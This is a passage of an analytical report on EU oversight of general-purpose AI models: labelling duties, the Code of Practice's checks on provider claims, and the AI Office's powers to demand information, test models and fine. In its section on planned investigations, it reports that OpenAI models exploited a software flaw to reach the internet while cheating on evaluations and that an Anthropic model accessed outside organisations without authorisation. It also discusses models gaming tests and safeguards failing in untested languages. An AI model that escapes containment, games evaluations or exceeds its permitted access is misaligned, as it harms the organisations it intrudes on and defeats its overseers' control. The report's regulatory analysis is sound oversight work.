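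Even so, a label shows where a text came from, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. Under the exception, a partisan website wouldn't have to label an AI-written article falsely claiming that a candidate had withdrawn, provided an editor had read it closely and the site took editorial responsibility for it. This would hold even if the editor knew the claim was false. A public health agency would have to label accurate AI-written advice if nobody had checked it before publication.

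The labelling duty doesn't cover most people who share falsehoods, because private users acting for non-professional purposes are not deployers. Platforms that merely pass on other people's content aren't deployers either, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which strongly encourage platforms to preserve the marks on AI-generated content. A company outside the EU must label a deepfake if it foresees that people in the EU will see it, but a foreign intelligence service that wants its posts to look like the work of ordinary voters is unlikely to label them.

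Labels also do little to weaken persuasion, at least in the experiment on AI-written policy messages described earlier, where readers believed the label but changed their views just as much. Machine-readable marks may be more useful. If 5,000 accounts post text with the same developer's mark, a platform can investigate whether one campaign runs them all, even if no reader notices the marks. This works only if the marks survive when people copy, translate or rewrite the text, which is harder to achieve than with an image file.

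### The labelling code and its grace period

A voluntary code sets out how to comply, as with the duties on systemic risk. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Providers that sign it commit to combining several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, which is information about a file's origin that others can verify. The code's first section is for providers and its second is for deployers. Signatories can choose a section but, unlike signatories of the disinformation code, can't choose individual commitments within it.

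About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small or recently founded companies, according to the European Commission. The signatories of the first section include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta also signed, although it rejected the entire Code for general-purpose models. Meta may have signed because marking content is a much narrower task than deciding which risks a model poses, and so leaves less room for the "over-reach" it had complained about.

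The Commission and the AI Board have judged the labelling code adequate. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that companies that don't sign are in much the same position as those that refuse the Code for general-purpose models. But national authorities do much of the enforcement of the labelling rules, so a company that uses its own method may have to convince several of them.

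Lawmakers gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to start marking their output, while newer systems had to comply from their release. Deployers got no grace period. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the journalist 高 (2026) reported that OpenAI used both digital content credentials and a watermark, had extended them to audio, and planned to add more formats, including text, as standards matured. Text would be the most important format for the intelligence service's posts, and the grace period for marking it has also ended.

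Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some countries were slow to prepare, however. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

### One false story from model to feed

Suppose a model produces a false story that a candidate has withdrawn from an election, a chatbot repeats it, someone posts it, and a platform recommends the post to millions of people. Different rules apply at each stage, and none of them simply prohibits the false claim.

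| Stage | Rule | Who must act | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI Act, Article 55, usually through the Code | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Assess and reduce the risk that the model helps people manipulate the public. The provider can probably set accidental errors aside. |
| Chatbot | AI Act, Article 50(1) and (2) | Provider of the chatbot | Tell users that they are talking to AI, and mark the answer so that computers can detect it. |
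| Chatbot | AI Act, Article 5 | Provider and deployer | Don't use manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. An honest error isn't covered. |
| Chatbot | DSA, Articles 34, 35 and 37 | Designated services only, such as ChatGPT's search function from January 2027 | Assess and reduce harm to elections, including harm from honest errors, and undergo a yearly audit. |
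| Post by a company, party or news site | AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Label a deepfake, or AI-written text on public matters that lacks human review and editorial responsibility. |
| Post by a private person | None of these rules | Nobody | No label is necessary. |
| Platform feed | DSA, Articles 34, 35 and 37 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once designated | Assess and reduce the feed's effect on elections, and undergo a yearly audit. |
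| Platform feed | Code of Conduct on Disinformation | Platforms that signed | Keep the commitments they chose, and report on them every six months. |

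## Checks on providers' claims that are built into the Code

The AI Code has no equivalent of the yearly outside audit that the Digital Services Act requires. When the invented company behind Calder tells the AI Office that its model's manipulation risk is acceptable, the Code relies on the company's own staff, outside evaluators the company selects, and employees willing to report a problem to check the claim. The AI Office can also investigate under the AI Act.

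### The abandoned performance indicators

The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, attached "potential" key performance indicators (KPIs) to many Measures. One was the "percentage of identified risks that have an unacceptable risk tier defined", with a target of 100%. This percentage showed only whether limits existed. Calder's company would have met the target for manipulation whether it set its limit at 5 points above professional campaigners or at 50, a level that models might never reach. Under the draft, the company was also to explain how it had chosen its tiers.

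Another KPI counted the tiers for which a company had described safeguards or stated that "such mitigations do not yet exist". The target was again 100%, so a company that admitted it had no safeguards could score as well as one with excellent safeguards. That admission would still be useful to the AI Office.

A few KPIs were meant to measure quality. One required a company's review of its own Framework to "yield a positive result", which would have given the reviewers a reason not to look closely. Another compared the Framework's rigour with that of similar companies' Frameworks, so a weak one would have passed if theirs were weak too. The most useful KPI required a positive assessment from an external auditor. The final text mentions third-party auditors only as a possible source of assurance, "if available".

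The drafters never fully explained why they removed the KPIs. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they noted that some people had read the KPIs on company responsibilities as compulsory, which the drafters had not intended. They also faced pressure for a lighter text. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures".

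That criticism applies to many of these KPIs, since writing down a tier is not an outcome, but the drafters could have replaced them with better ones. For manipulation, they could have asked every company what share of requests for mass-produced political messages its model refuses. Calder's release version wrote 70 of the 500 messages that testers requested, so its refusal rate would be 86%. Companies might train their models to do well on that one test, but the AI Office could at least compare their figures.

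### Five random samples

The Code's final text relies on other checks. Calder's report could mislead the AI Office in several ways, and the check most likely to reveal the problem depends on how the report misleads.

| Possible fault | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model refused to argue in many of the test conversations | Random samples |
| The company skipped a test that its Framework promised | Yearly review of the Framework |
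| The company's testers got too little out of the model | Outside evaluators before release |
| The safeguards fail against an unexpected kind of request | Outside evaluators after release |
| The company ran the experiment three times and reported the lowest result | An employee who speaks up |
| The company's limit is too lenient | None, because the company sets the limit |

A Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the company must supply more if the AI Office asks. The report must also include any test run that materially affected the company's understanding of a risk. For Calder's persuasion experiment, the samples would be five conversations in which the model tried to change somebody's mind. An official could read them to see whether the model argued seriously and in good Polish. If the model had refused to take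 sides in half the conversations, the measured effect of 9 points would understate its ability to persuade.

How much five conversations reveal depends on how common the fault is:

| Share of conversations with the fault | Chance that five samples include at least one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 30% | 83% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

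Five samples are enough to reveal a badly run experiment, but they usually won't include a fault that affects one conversation in 20. The AI Office has the right to ask for more samples, which is very useful if it has the staff to read them.

Samples cannot confirm the 9-point figure itself, because it comes from ratings that thousands of people gave before and after their conversations, and the company doesn't have to include those ratings. The AI Office also has to trust the company to pick the conversations at random, because the Code doesn't require an outsider to make or supervise the selection.

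### The company's review of itself

The drafters revised the yearly review more than once. In this review, a company assesses whether its Framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed a yearly assessment of both questions for the company's board. The second draft called for a review of adequacy every six months and a check on compliance with the Framework six months after each release.

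Providers complained that a separate check on their past conduct meant a lot of paperwork for little gain in safety. The third draft dropped the check and moved part of it into updates of the Model Report. Samwald and colleagues restored it in the final text. If a company's lapses suggest a risk of more, the company must also plan corrective steps.

If Calder's Framework promised an experiment in three countries and the company ran it only in Germany, this review should reveal the omission. But Calder goes on the market on 1 June 2027, so the first regular review could take place as late as June 2028, long after the October election in the earlier example. A serious incident or a clear failure of the safeguards could require an earlier review.

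The review is less likely to change the limit of 5 points. The company's staff may judge whether a document that they or their colleagues wrote is adequate. The first draft required them to present the review to the board, but the final text does not.

### Who inside the company may object

Commitment 8 tries to make sure that someone other than the people selling the model looks at its risks. It divides the work into four responsibilities, and a large company can satisfy the main Measure by assigning them as follows:

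- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risks.
- The executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- At least one executive who does not run those parts of the business, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

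The company must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power. At Calder's company, the head of product might want to release the model in June. The chief risk officer could object that the model's lead over campaigners might be as large as 2.8 points, close to the cut-off of 3, and that 15-minute conversations are weak evidence about a companion app. A risk officer with the budget could then order a longer experiment.

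The AI Office can check that these jobs exist, because the Framework has to describe them. It is harder to find out whether the risk officer objected and whether anyone listened. The Model Report must explain how the company decided to proceed, but the company writes the report. The third draft also called for internal auditors to be organisationally independent of the executives, whereas the looser final text requires an internal audit function "or equivalent".

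DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study from the Commission department for digital policy, examines how companies should interpret this Commitment. It was published on 28 October 2026, more than a year after companies began signing the Code. The study focuses on how to divide the four responsibilities, the question it finds most in need of clarification. It combines legal analysis with best practices from other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. Such a checklist can help officials spot a missing role, but they will still need minutes, emails or interviews to learn how much influence the risk officer has.

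### Scores for published frameworks

Researchers outside the companies have to work from public documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from leading companies' documents that are relevant to each Measure in the safety part of the third draft. The comparison helps show whether the Code asked for anything new to the industry. It doesn't assess compliance, and a passage in a policy doesn't prove that the company follows it.

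*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the organisation SaferAI, scores 12 companies' frameworks, although not against the Code. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have improved their frameworks considerably by adopting what other companies' frameworks already contained.

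The gap between common and best practice was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best available practices added up to 75%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Under Commitment 8, providers undertake to establish these kinds of roles.

Two other results are directly relevant to manipulation and misinformation. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Under the Code, false content gets a full assessment only if a company looks beyond the four mandatory risks and decides that it is systemic. A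 company with the habits Stelling and colleagues describe would be unlikely to do this.

The scores don't show that these companies were breaking the Code. Some may have had a risk officer without saying so publicly, and the Frameworks they send to the AI Office can be more detailed than their public documents. The researchers also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, which was also a weakness of the abandoned KPIs.

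### Outside evaluators before release

The strongest check in the final text is in Appendix 3.5, which requires a company to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk it has identified, in addition to running its own tests. The company may not control the evaluators or have them financially dependent on it. They need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and secure systems for handling what they learn. The company must give them the same kind of access, information and time as its own testers, and it may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

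An outside team could repeat Calder's persuasion experiment with different participants and its own instructions to the model. If the version without safeguards moved opinions by 11 points and the campaigners still moved them by 7, Calder's lead would be 4 points. That is above the company's cut-off of 3, so the company could no longer call the risk acceptable under its own rules. It would have to explain why the new result was wrong, or add safeguards and assess the model again.

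The evaluators would not have to say whether 3 points was a sensible cut-off, because the final text requires only tests of the model. The first draft suggested that experts might also review a company's Framework and reports, and the second draft encouraged this. No one outside the company would have to look at Calder's 31 wrong answers about voting either, because the company decided that false content was not a systemic risk.

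The company also chooses who tests its model. It must explain its choice in the Model Report and include any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The definition of independence rules out financial dependence but doesn't specify how much paid work would create it. Earning most of its income from one developer would clearly make an evaluator dependent, but earning a tenth might not.

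A company can skip outside testing if the company itself judges that the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. It can also skip this testing if it can't find qualified evaluators despite starting early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For Calder, widening the safety margin from 2 points to 2.5 would lower the cut-off from 3 points to 2.5, and a possible lead of 2.8 would then be too high. But the Code doesn't specify how much wider the margin should be, and a company could decide that a tenth of a point was enough.

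### How outside assessment changed between drafts

| Text | Testing by outsiders before release | Access for outsiders after release | Longest delay to publishing findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Sufficient" expert testing | "Meaningful" independent testing | Not specified |
| Second draft | Only if the company could not show that the model added no risk, or lacked expertise | "Non-restrictive" access to released models | 60 days, in a KPI |
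| Third draft | For every identified systemic risk, with exceptions | Free research access, including to models without some safeguards | 30 days |
| Final text | For every identified systemic risk, with exceptions | Free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards | 30 business days |

The first draft did not settle when outside assessment should be required, and its drafters asked readers when it would be "counterproductive or unnecessary". Providers replied that competent assessors were scarce and the requirement would be onerous, and they feared it would become a system of approval before release. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing. The compromise in the second draft largely favoured the providers. A company could avoid outside assessment by showing that its model was no riskier than those already on the EU market and that its own experts were good enough.

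The third draft made outside testing the general rule but gave companies until November 2025 to find assessors. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed that providers would find it harder to exclude themselves. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters thought the role of external evaluations was still unclear. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome".

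*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another paper in the German lobby register, set out the industry's case in more detail. It pointed out that recital 114 of the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It also argued that mandatory external testing would not be worth the resources because the science of evaluation was too new and there were too few assessors. It said the Code should encourage outside assessment only if a model posed more risk than existing ones and the provider lacked the expertise to assess it but could find someone qualified. Like Hugging Face, the paper also called for removing harmful manipulation from the mandatory list.

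The paper is right about the recital, but a voluntary code can ask for more than the legal minimum, and a company that objects can comply with the Act in another way. The shortage of assessors is a difficulty, which the final text addresses by exempting companies that search for assessors and find none. The argument that the science is young is the least convincing. When researchers have no settled method for measuring manipulation, a second team's result is especially valuable because it shows how much the first result depended on the first team's choices.

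Requiring outside testing only when a developer lacked expertise would also have weakened the check considerably. A large developer would rarely admit to having too few experts, and independent tests are meant to find mistakes that a capable and confident team has missed.

### Free access after release

Once a model is on the market, and unless the exemption for similar models applies, the company must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version. They also get the matching version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). The company must publish its criteria for selecting applicants.

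A university team could repeat the test on both versions of Calder with 500 requests for messages meant to discourage voting. It might find that the release version refuses such requests in German but writes almost all of the messages in Slovak, a language the company never tested. By comparing the two versions, the team could show how much of Calder's safety depends on its filters.

Repeating the persuasion experiment would be harder, because outsiders would get free use of the model but would still have to pay for 6,000 participants. Their access also doesn't include records of how customers use Calder. They could therefore show that a propagandist can get past the safeguards, but not how often this has happened.

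A company could sue evaluators who embarrass it or close their accounts. Under the Code, companies may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. For example, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing weaknesses, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

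Thirty business days is six weeks, a long time in an election campaign. If the university team told Calder's company about the Slovak messages on 6 September 2027, the company could block publication until 18 October, the day after the vote in the earlier example. Under the third draft's limit of 30 calendar days, the team could have published on 6 October. It is fair to give the company some time to repair its filters before others learn how to avoid them. But the team could warn the public that the safeguards fail in one language without publishing the requests that get past them, and there is little reason to delay that warning for six weeks.

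### Employees who report a problem

If Calder's company had run its experiment three times, found leads of 4, 3.5 and 2 points over the campaigners, and reported only the last, it would have broken its promise to provide all relevant results. The samples, the outside test and the yearly review might all fail to reveal this, but the people who ran the first two experiments would know.

Employees who report breaches of the AI Act get their legal protection mainly from the EU's whistleblower directive, which Article 87 of the Act applies to such reports. The directive requires confidential reporting channels, an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. It also prohibits dismissing, demoting or harassing someone for making a report. Employees can also report directly to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool.

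The Code adds less on whistleblowing than its second draft did. That draft devoted a Commitment to the subject, with KPIs on anonymous channels, yearly awareness campaigns and response times. Critics worried that restating the EU whistleblowing directive in different words would create legal confusion, so the third draft reduced the Commitment to a promise not to retaliate and to remind workers each year of any AI Office mailbox for such reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the protections had "seemingly" been "stripped back".

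The final text went further and removed the separate Commitment. Informing workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against them are now only examples of what indicates a "healthy risk culture". A company that retaliated against workers and didn't inform them of the policy would find it hard to claim such a culture, but it would not be breaking an explicit promise. This matters most at companies with fewer than 50 employees. The drafters had included the promise in the third draft partly because of concerns that the directive didn't apply to these companies.

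The change also matters for employees who disagree with a company's judgement. Someone who reveals the two missing experiments is reporting a probable breach of the Act's duty to assess risks. An employee who tells the AI Office that a limit of 5 points is far too lenient may not be reporting a breach, because the Act sets no limit. The directive might not protect this employee, since it protects reports of breaches, but the Code's example of non-retaliation would, since it refers to any information about systemic risks that a person reasonably believes to be true.

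## The AI Office's powers to demand information and test models

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers and test their models, and the Commission has been able to order changes, take a model off the market or impose fines. The AI Office therefore no longer has to depend on what companies and whistleblowers choose to tell it. These powers cover every provider with a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those that never signed the Code. For signatories, the Commission has promised to focus on whether they adhere to the Code.

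### Complaints and alerts

Article 89 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, lets the AI Office monitor providers' compliance, including whether signatories follow the Code. It also gives companies that build products on someone else's model the right to complain about the model's provider. Suppose the invented companion app runs on Calder, and its maker notices that the model keeps generating false claims that a candidate has withdrawn. If the maker believes Calder's company never properly assessed this risk, it can send the Commission a complaint that sets out the facts and names the provision it thinks the company has breached.

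The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints in any official EU language and promises confidentiality but not anonymity, so a small app maker may hesitate to complain about the only supplier of its most important component.

Nobody else has an equivalent right. The European Commission's AI Act complaints tool is open to the public but excludes complaints about the duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55. A voter who received the wrong polling date from a model can't use the tool to complain about that model, and neither can a fact-checking organisation that has collected 1,000 such answers.

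The organisation could take its evidence to the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. An alert needs a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. That is 31 experts if all 60 vote. The panel needs authorisation from only a third of its members, or 20 experts, to ask the Commission to request information from a company.

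The panel has to give facts and reasons in an alert, but it doesn't have to accuse anyone of breaking the law. It could therefore raise the case of the chatbot that gives 300,000 people the wrong polling date, even if the provider had decided the risk wasn't systemic and had no incident to report. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It could ask Calder's company for the ratings behind the persuasion experiment, which the Model Report doesn't have to include, or ask why the company decided that 31 wrong answers about voting posed no systemic risk. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion with the company. The request must state its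 legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for supplying incorrect information, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write.

The Commission called its first requests "simple", a term with a particular meaning in other EU laws. In competition cases and under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a company for giving an incorrect or misleading answer to a simple request, but not for failing to answer. To compel an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision, which the company can challenge in court.

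Article 91 doesn't make this distinction. It mentions only requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with one. Stan (2026) also reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is enough for a fine. A provider that treated a "simple request" under the AI Act as optional would run a serious risk. It could argue that Article 91 requires the Commission to warn only about incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, not about silence, but this argument would probably fail because Article 101 is clear.

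A company can also be fined for giving the Commission a false answer, even if the Commission never proves that the company's risk assessment was inadequate. In the earlier example, Calder's company ran its experiment three times and reported only the most favourable result. If the Commission asked how many times it had run the experiment, the company could be fined for answering "once". Negligence is enough for a fine, for example if a lawyer replied without asking the research team.

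### Testing the model

If the documents don't show whether a provider complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel, even if it doesn't suspect the provider of breaking a rule. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

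*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how demands for access to a model work. Unlike a request for information, a demand for access takes the form of a decision that specifies the technical means, conditions and deadline. Access can cover the model's parameters, the computers that run it and everything the provider's own employees can use. Testers may also inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it.

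The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. In tests for manipulation, a company that could read the testers' conversations might train its model to behave well in just those situations. With logging off, Calder's company wouldn't know whether officials were testing German policy debates or Slovak messages telling people not to vote.

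The Commission can appoint outside experts to run these tests. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, hire them through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Under the Code, companies select their own outside evaluators. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out, but applying the rule strictly could exclude many experienced testers, because AI developers are their main customers. The provider can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

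### Orders and fines

Article 93 calls the next step a "request" for measures, but ignoring one can lead to a fine, so it is effectively an order. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to:

- comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and representatives in Articles 53 and 54
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
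- restrict access to the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it

The Commission's power to order compliance doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If Calder's company had never assessed manipulation, the Commission apparently couldn't use this power to make it do so. The Commission could fine the company for the omission, or test the model itself and order safeguards if the results were serious enough. The company could also offer safeguards during a structured dialogue, and the Commission could make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A binding promise to block mass-produced political messages, for example, would be much easier to enforce than the Code's requirement for "appropriate" safeguards.

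Most of these steps are too slow for an election campaign. In the earlier timeline, Calder's company discovers a campaign on 4 October 2027, 13 days before the vote. Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

The regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures in urgent cases, which can include keeping a model off the market before formal proceedings open. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Democracy should qualify, because Article 1 in ETO's copy of the Act lists it among the things the law protects. The Commission also needs initial evidence that the provider broke the Act. A successful disinformation campaign isn't enough in itself, because a propagandist can get past reasonable safeguards. A provider might also challenge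 the power in court, since Articles 89 to 93 of the Act don't mention interim measures.

Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The companies in this table are invented.

| Provider | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Share of turnover |
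|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| Medium-sized developer | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| Calder's company | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| Large technology group | €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion | 3% |

For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is fixed at €15 million, so the smaller the company, the larger the share of its turnover the fine can take. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small companies, though every fine must be proportionate. A €15 million fine could ruin the small developer, while the large group's maximum of €3 billion equals about 11 days of its sales.

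The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but Article 101 doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. A signatory that made an honest mistake while following the Code should be able to expect a lower fine, but one that promised to run an experiment and secretly skipped it might deserve a higher one. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

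The article refers to "periodic penalty payments", which grow for as long as a company refuses to cooperate, but it does not expressly grant the power to impose them. A very rich company might therefore decide that paying a single fine is better than handing over its model, though it would still risk losing access to the EU market.

The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each request for information, demand for access or other investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. The Commission could therefore still impose a fine based on evidence about an election that emerges long after the vote.

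### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected providers to have checked whether their models counted as general-purpose and posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

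In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

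A company that waits for the Office's request before recording its reasons has to reconstruct old decisions under a deadline, and may be fined for mistakes. Even a developer that believes the systemic-risk rules don't apply to it needs a record of how much computation it used and how it counted. Calder's company would need a dated note explaining why it set aside false content, with the 1,000 test questions and the results of the older models it used for comparison.

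Neither account mentions a question about manipulation. But the questions about monitoring could cover it, because OpenAI's published policy relies on monitoring after release to deal with manipulation. If the Office asked how many influence campaigns OpenAI had found, how it looked for them and how long they had been running, it could begin to judge whether monitoring can adequately replace testing.

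### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first dispute, over security, began with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in other companies' software to reach the internet while trying to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

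Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

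Opening proceedings formally starts a process that can end in a fine, and the Commission can close it by decision. Opening them wouldn't mean that either company had broken the law. The Commission can demand documents and test models before it opens proceedings.

As of 6 December 2026, no reported request, investigation or order under the Act's rules for models has been specifically about manipulation or misinformation. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel's special meeting on 9 October also dealt with other subjects: incidents of loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop more capable AI. The Office's priorities are understandable after two series of break-ins, but they leave companies with no official indication of what a good assessment of manipulation looks like.

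### Does the Act cover testing before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act didn't apply to their tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research, development or prototyping, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release. The Act's opening provision on scope also refers to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. On this reading, a model that escapes from a laboratory before release isn't yet subject to Article 55, even if it does serious damage. Other laws, including those against hacking, would still apply.

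Stanciuc reports the opposing view, from Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this to some extent, because its duty to assess risks also covers a model's development. It would be odd for the law to require that assessment but ignore everything that happened during development.

The two provisions can be reconciled. A company that releases a model must have assessed it properly beforehand, and the Commission can punish it for failing to do so once the model is on the market. Until then, the exemption covers the company's experiments. This reading is consistent with the wording of both articles, but it leaves out dangerous models that the company never releases.

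The Commission might be able to avoid the question, because Stan reported that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market when it escaped, the exemption for pre-release research shouldn't apply to it. The Commission would have a weaker case on any model that the public had never been able to use.

The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A break-in at another company appears to fall outside that definition, even though it affects the real world, because neither developer intended its model to attack anyone.

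The dispute matters less for manipulation than for escapes, because a model usually has to reach the public before it can mislead many people. If Calder's company skipped its persuasion experiment in April 2027, the Commission could act once the model went on sale in June. The dispute would matter if the company kept a more persuasive model for itself and used it to write political messages. That use would be neither research nor testing, so the exemption shouldn't protect the company. But the Commission would still have to explain how the rules for providers covered a model that had never been on the market.

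### Staff and pace

The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan. The Agence Europe journalist Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, with support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The Code's drafters estimated that up to 15 companies have models with systemic risk. If there are 15, a unit of 36 has between two and three people for each company. The staff have to cover manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and read every Framework and Model Report.

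The Office can extend this capacity with contractors and the scientific panel, and Mätzler noted that it had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Office is still developing its methods, and in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, it asked experts for input on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

Outside experts can run a test, but officials must decide what to test and whether the results justify an order. They must also defend that decision against some of the richest companies in the world.

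Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) also questioned the pace, putting the wait for access at three months. The article appeared on 10 September, so much of that wait probably came before August, while the Commission still depended on the company's goodwill. Pisonero Hernández quoted Virkkunen as saying that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" once the new powers took effect, which would make a similar delay in 2027 harder to excuse.

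On 9 October, Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with AI agents that escape human control, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). A few days later, she said the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Her statements address calls for new legislation, but not doubts about whether the Office has enough staff to use its existing powers.

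### What an official test could find out about manipulation

If the AI Office had the same access as the company's own employees, its testers could read Calder's system prompt for instructions to favour a candidate and search its training data for signs that the company had rewarded persuasion. They could also ask Calder, in each of the EU's 24 official languages, to write messages discouraging people from voting, and measure how often it refuses. They could then give the same requests to other companies' models and compare the refusals.

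None of this would show whether Calder changes anyone's mind. For that, the Office would need an experiment with people, and a large one. The company's experiment had 6,000 participants and put Calder's lead over professional campaigners at 2 points, with a margin of error of 0.8. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so a test ten times smaller would have a margin about three times as wide. This table assumes that the Office also measured a lead of 2 points:

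| Participants | Margin of error | Range for Calder's lead | Is the lead below the company's cut-off of 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
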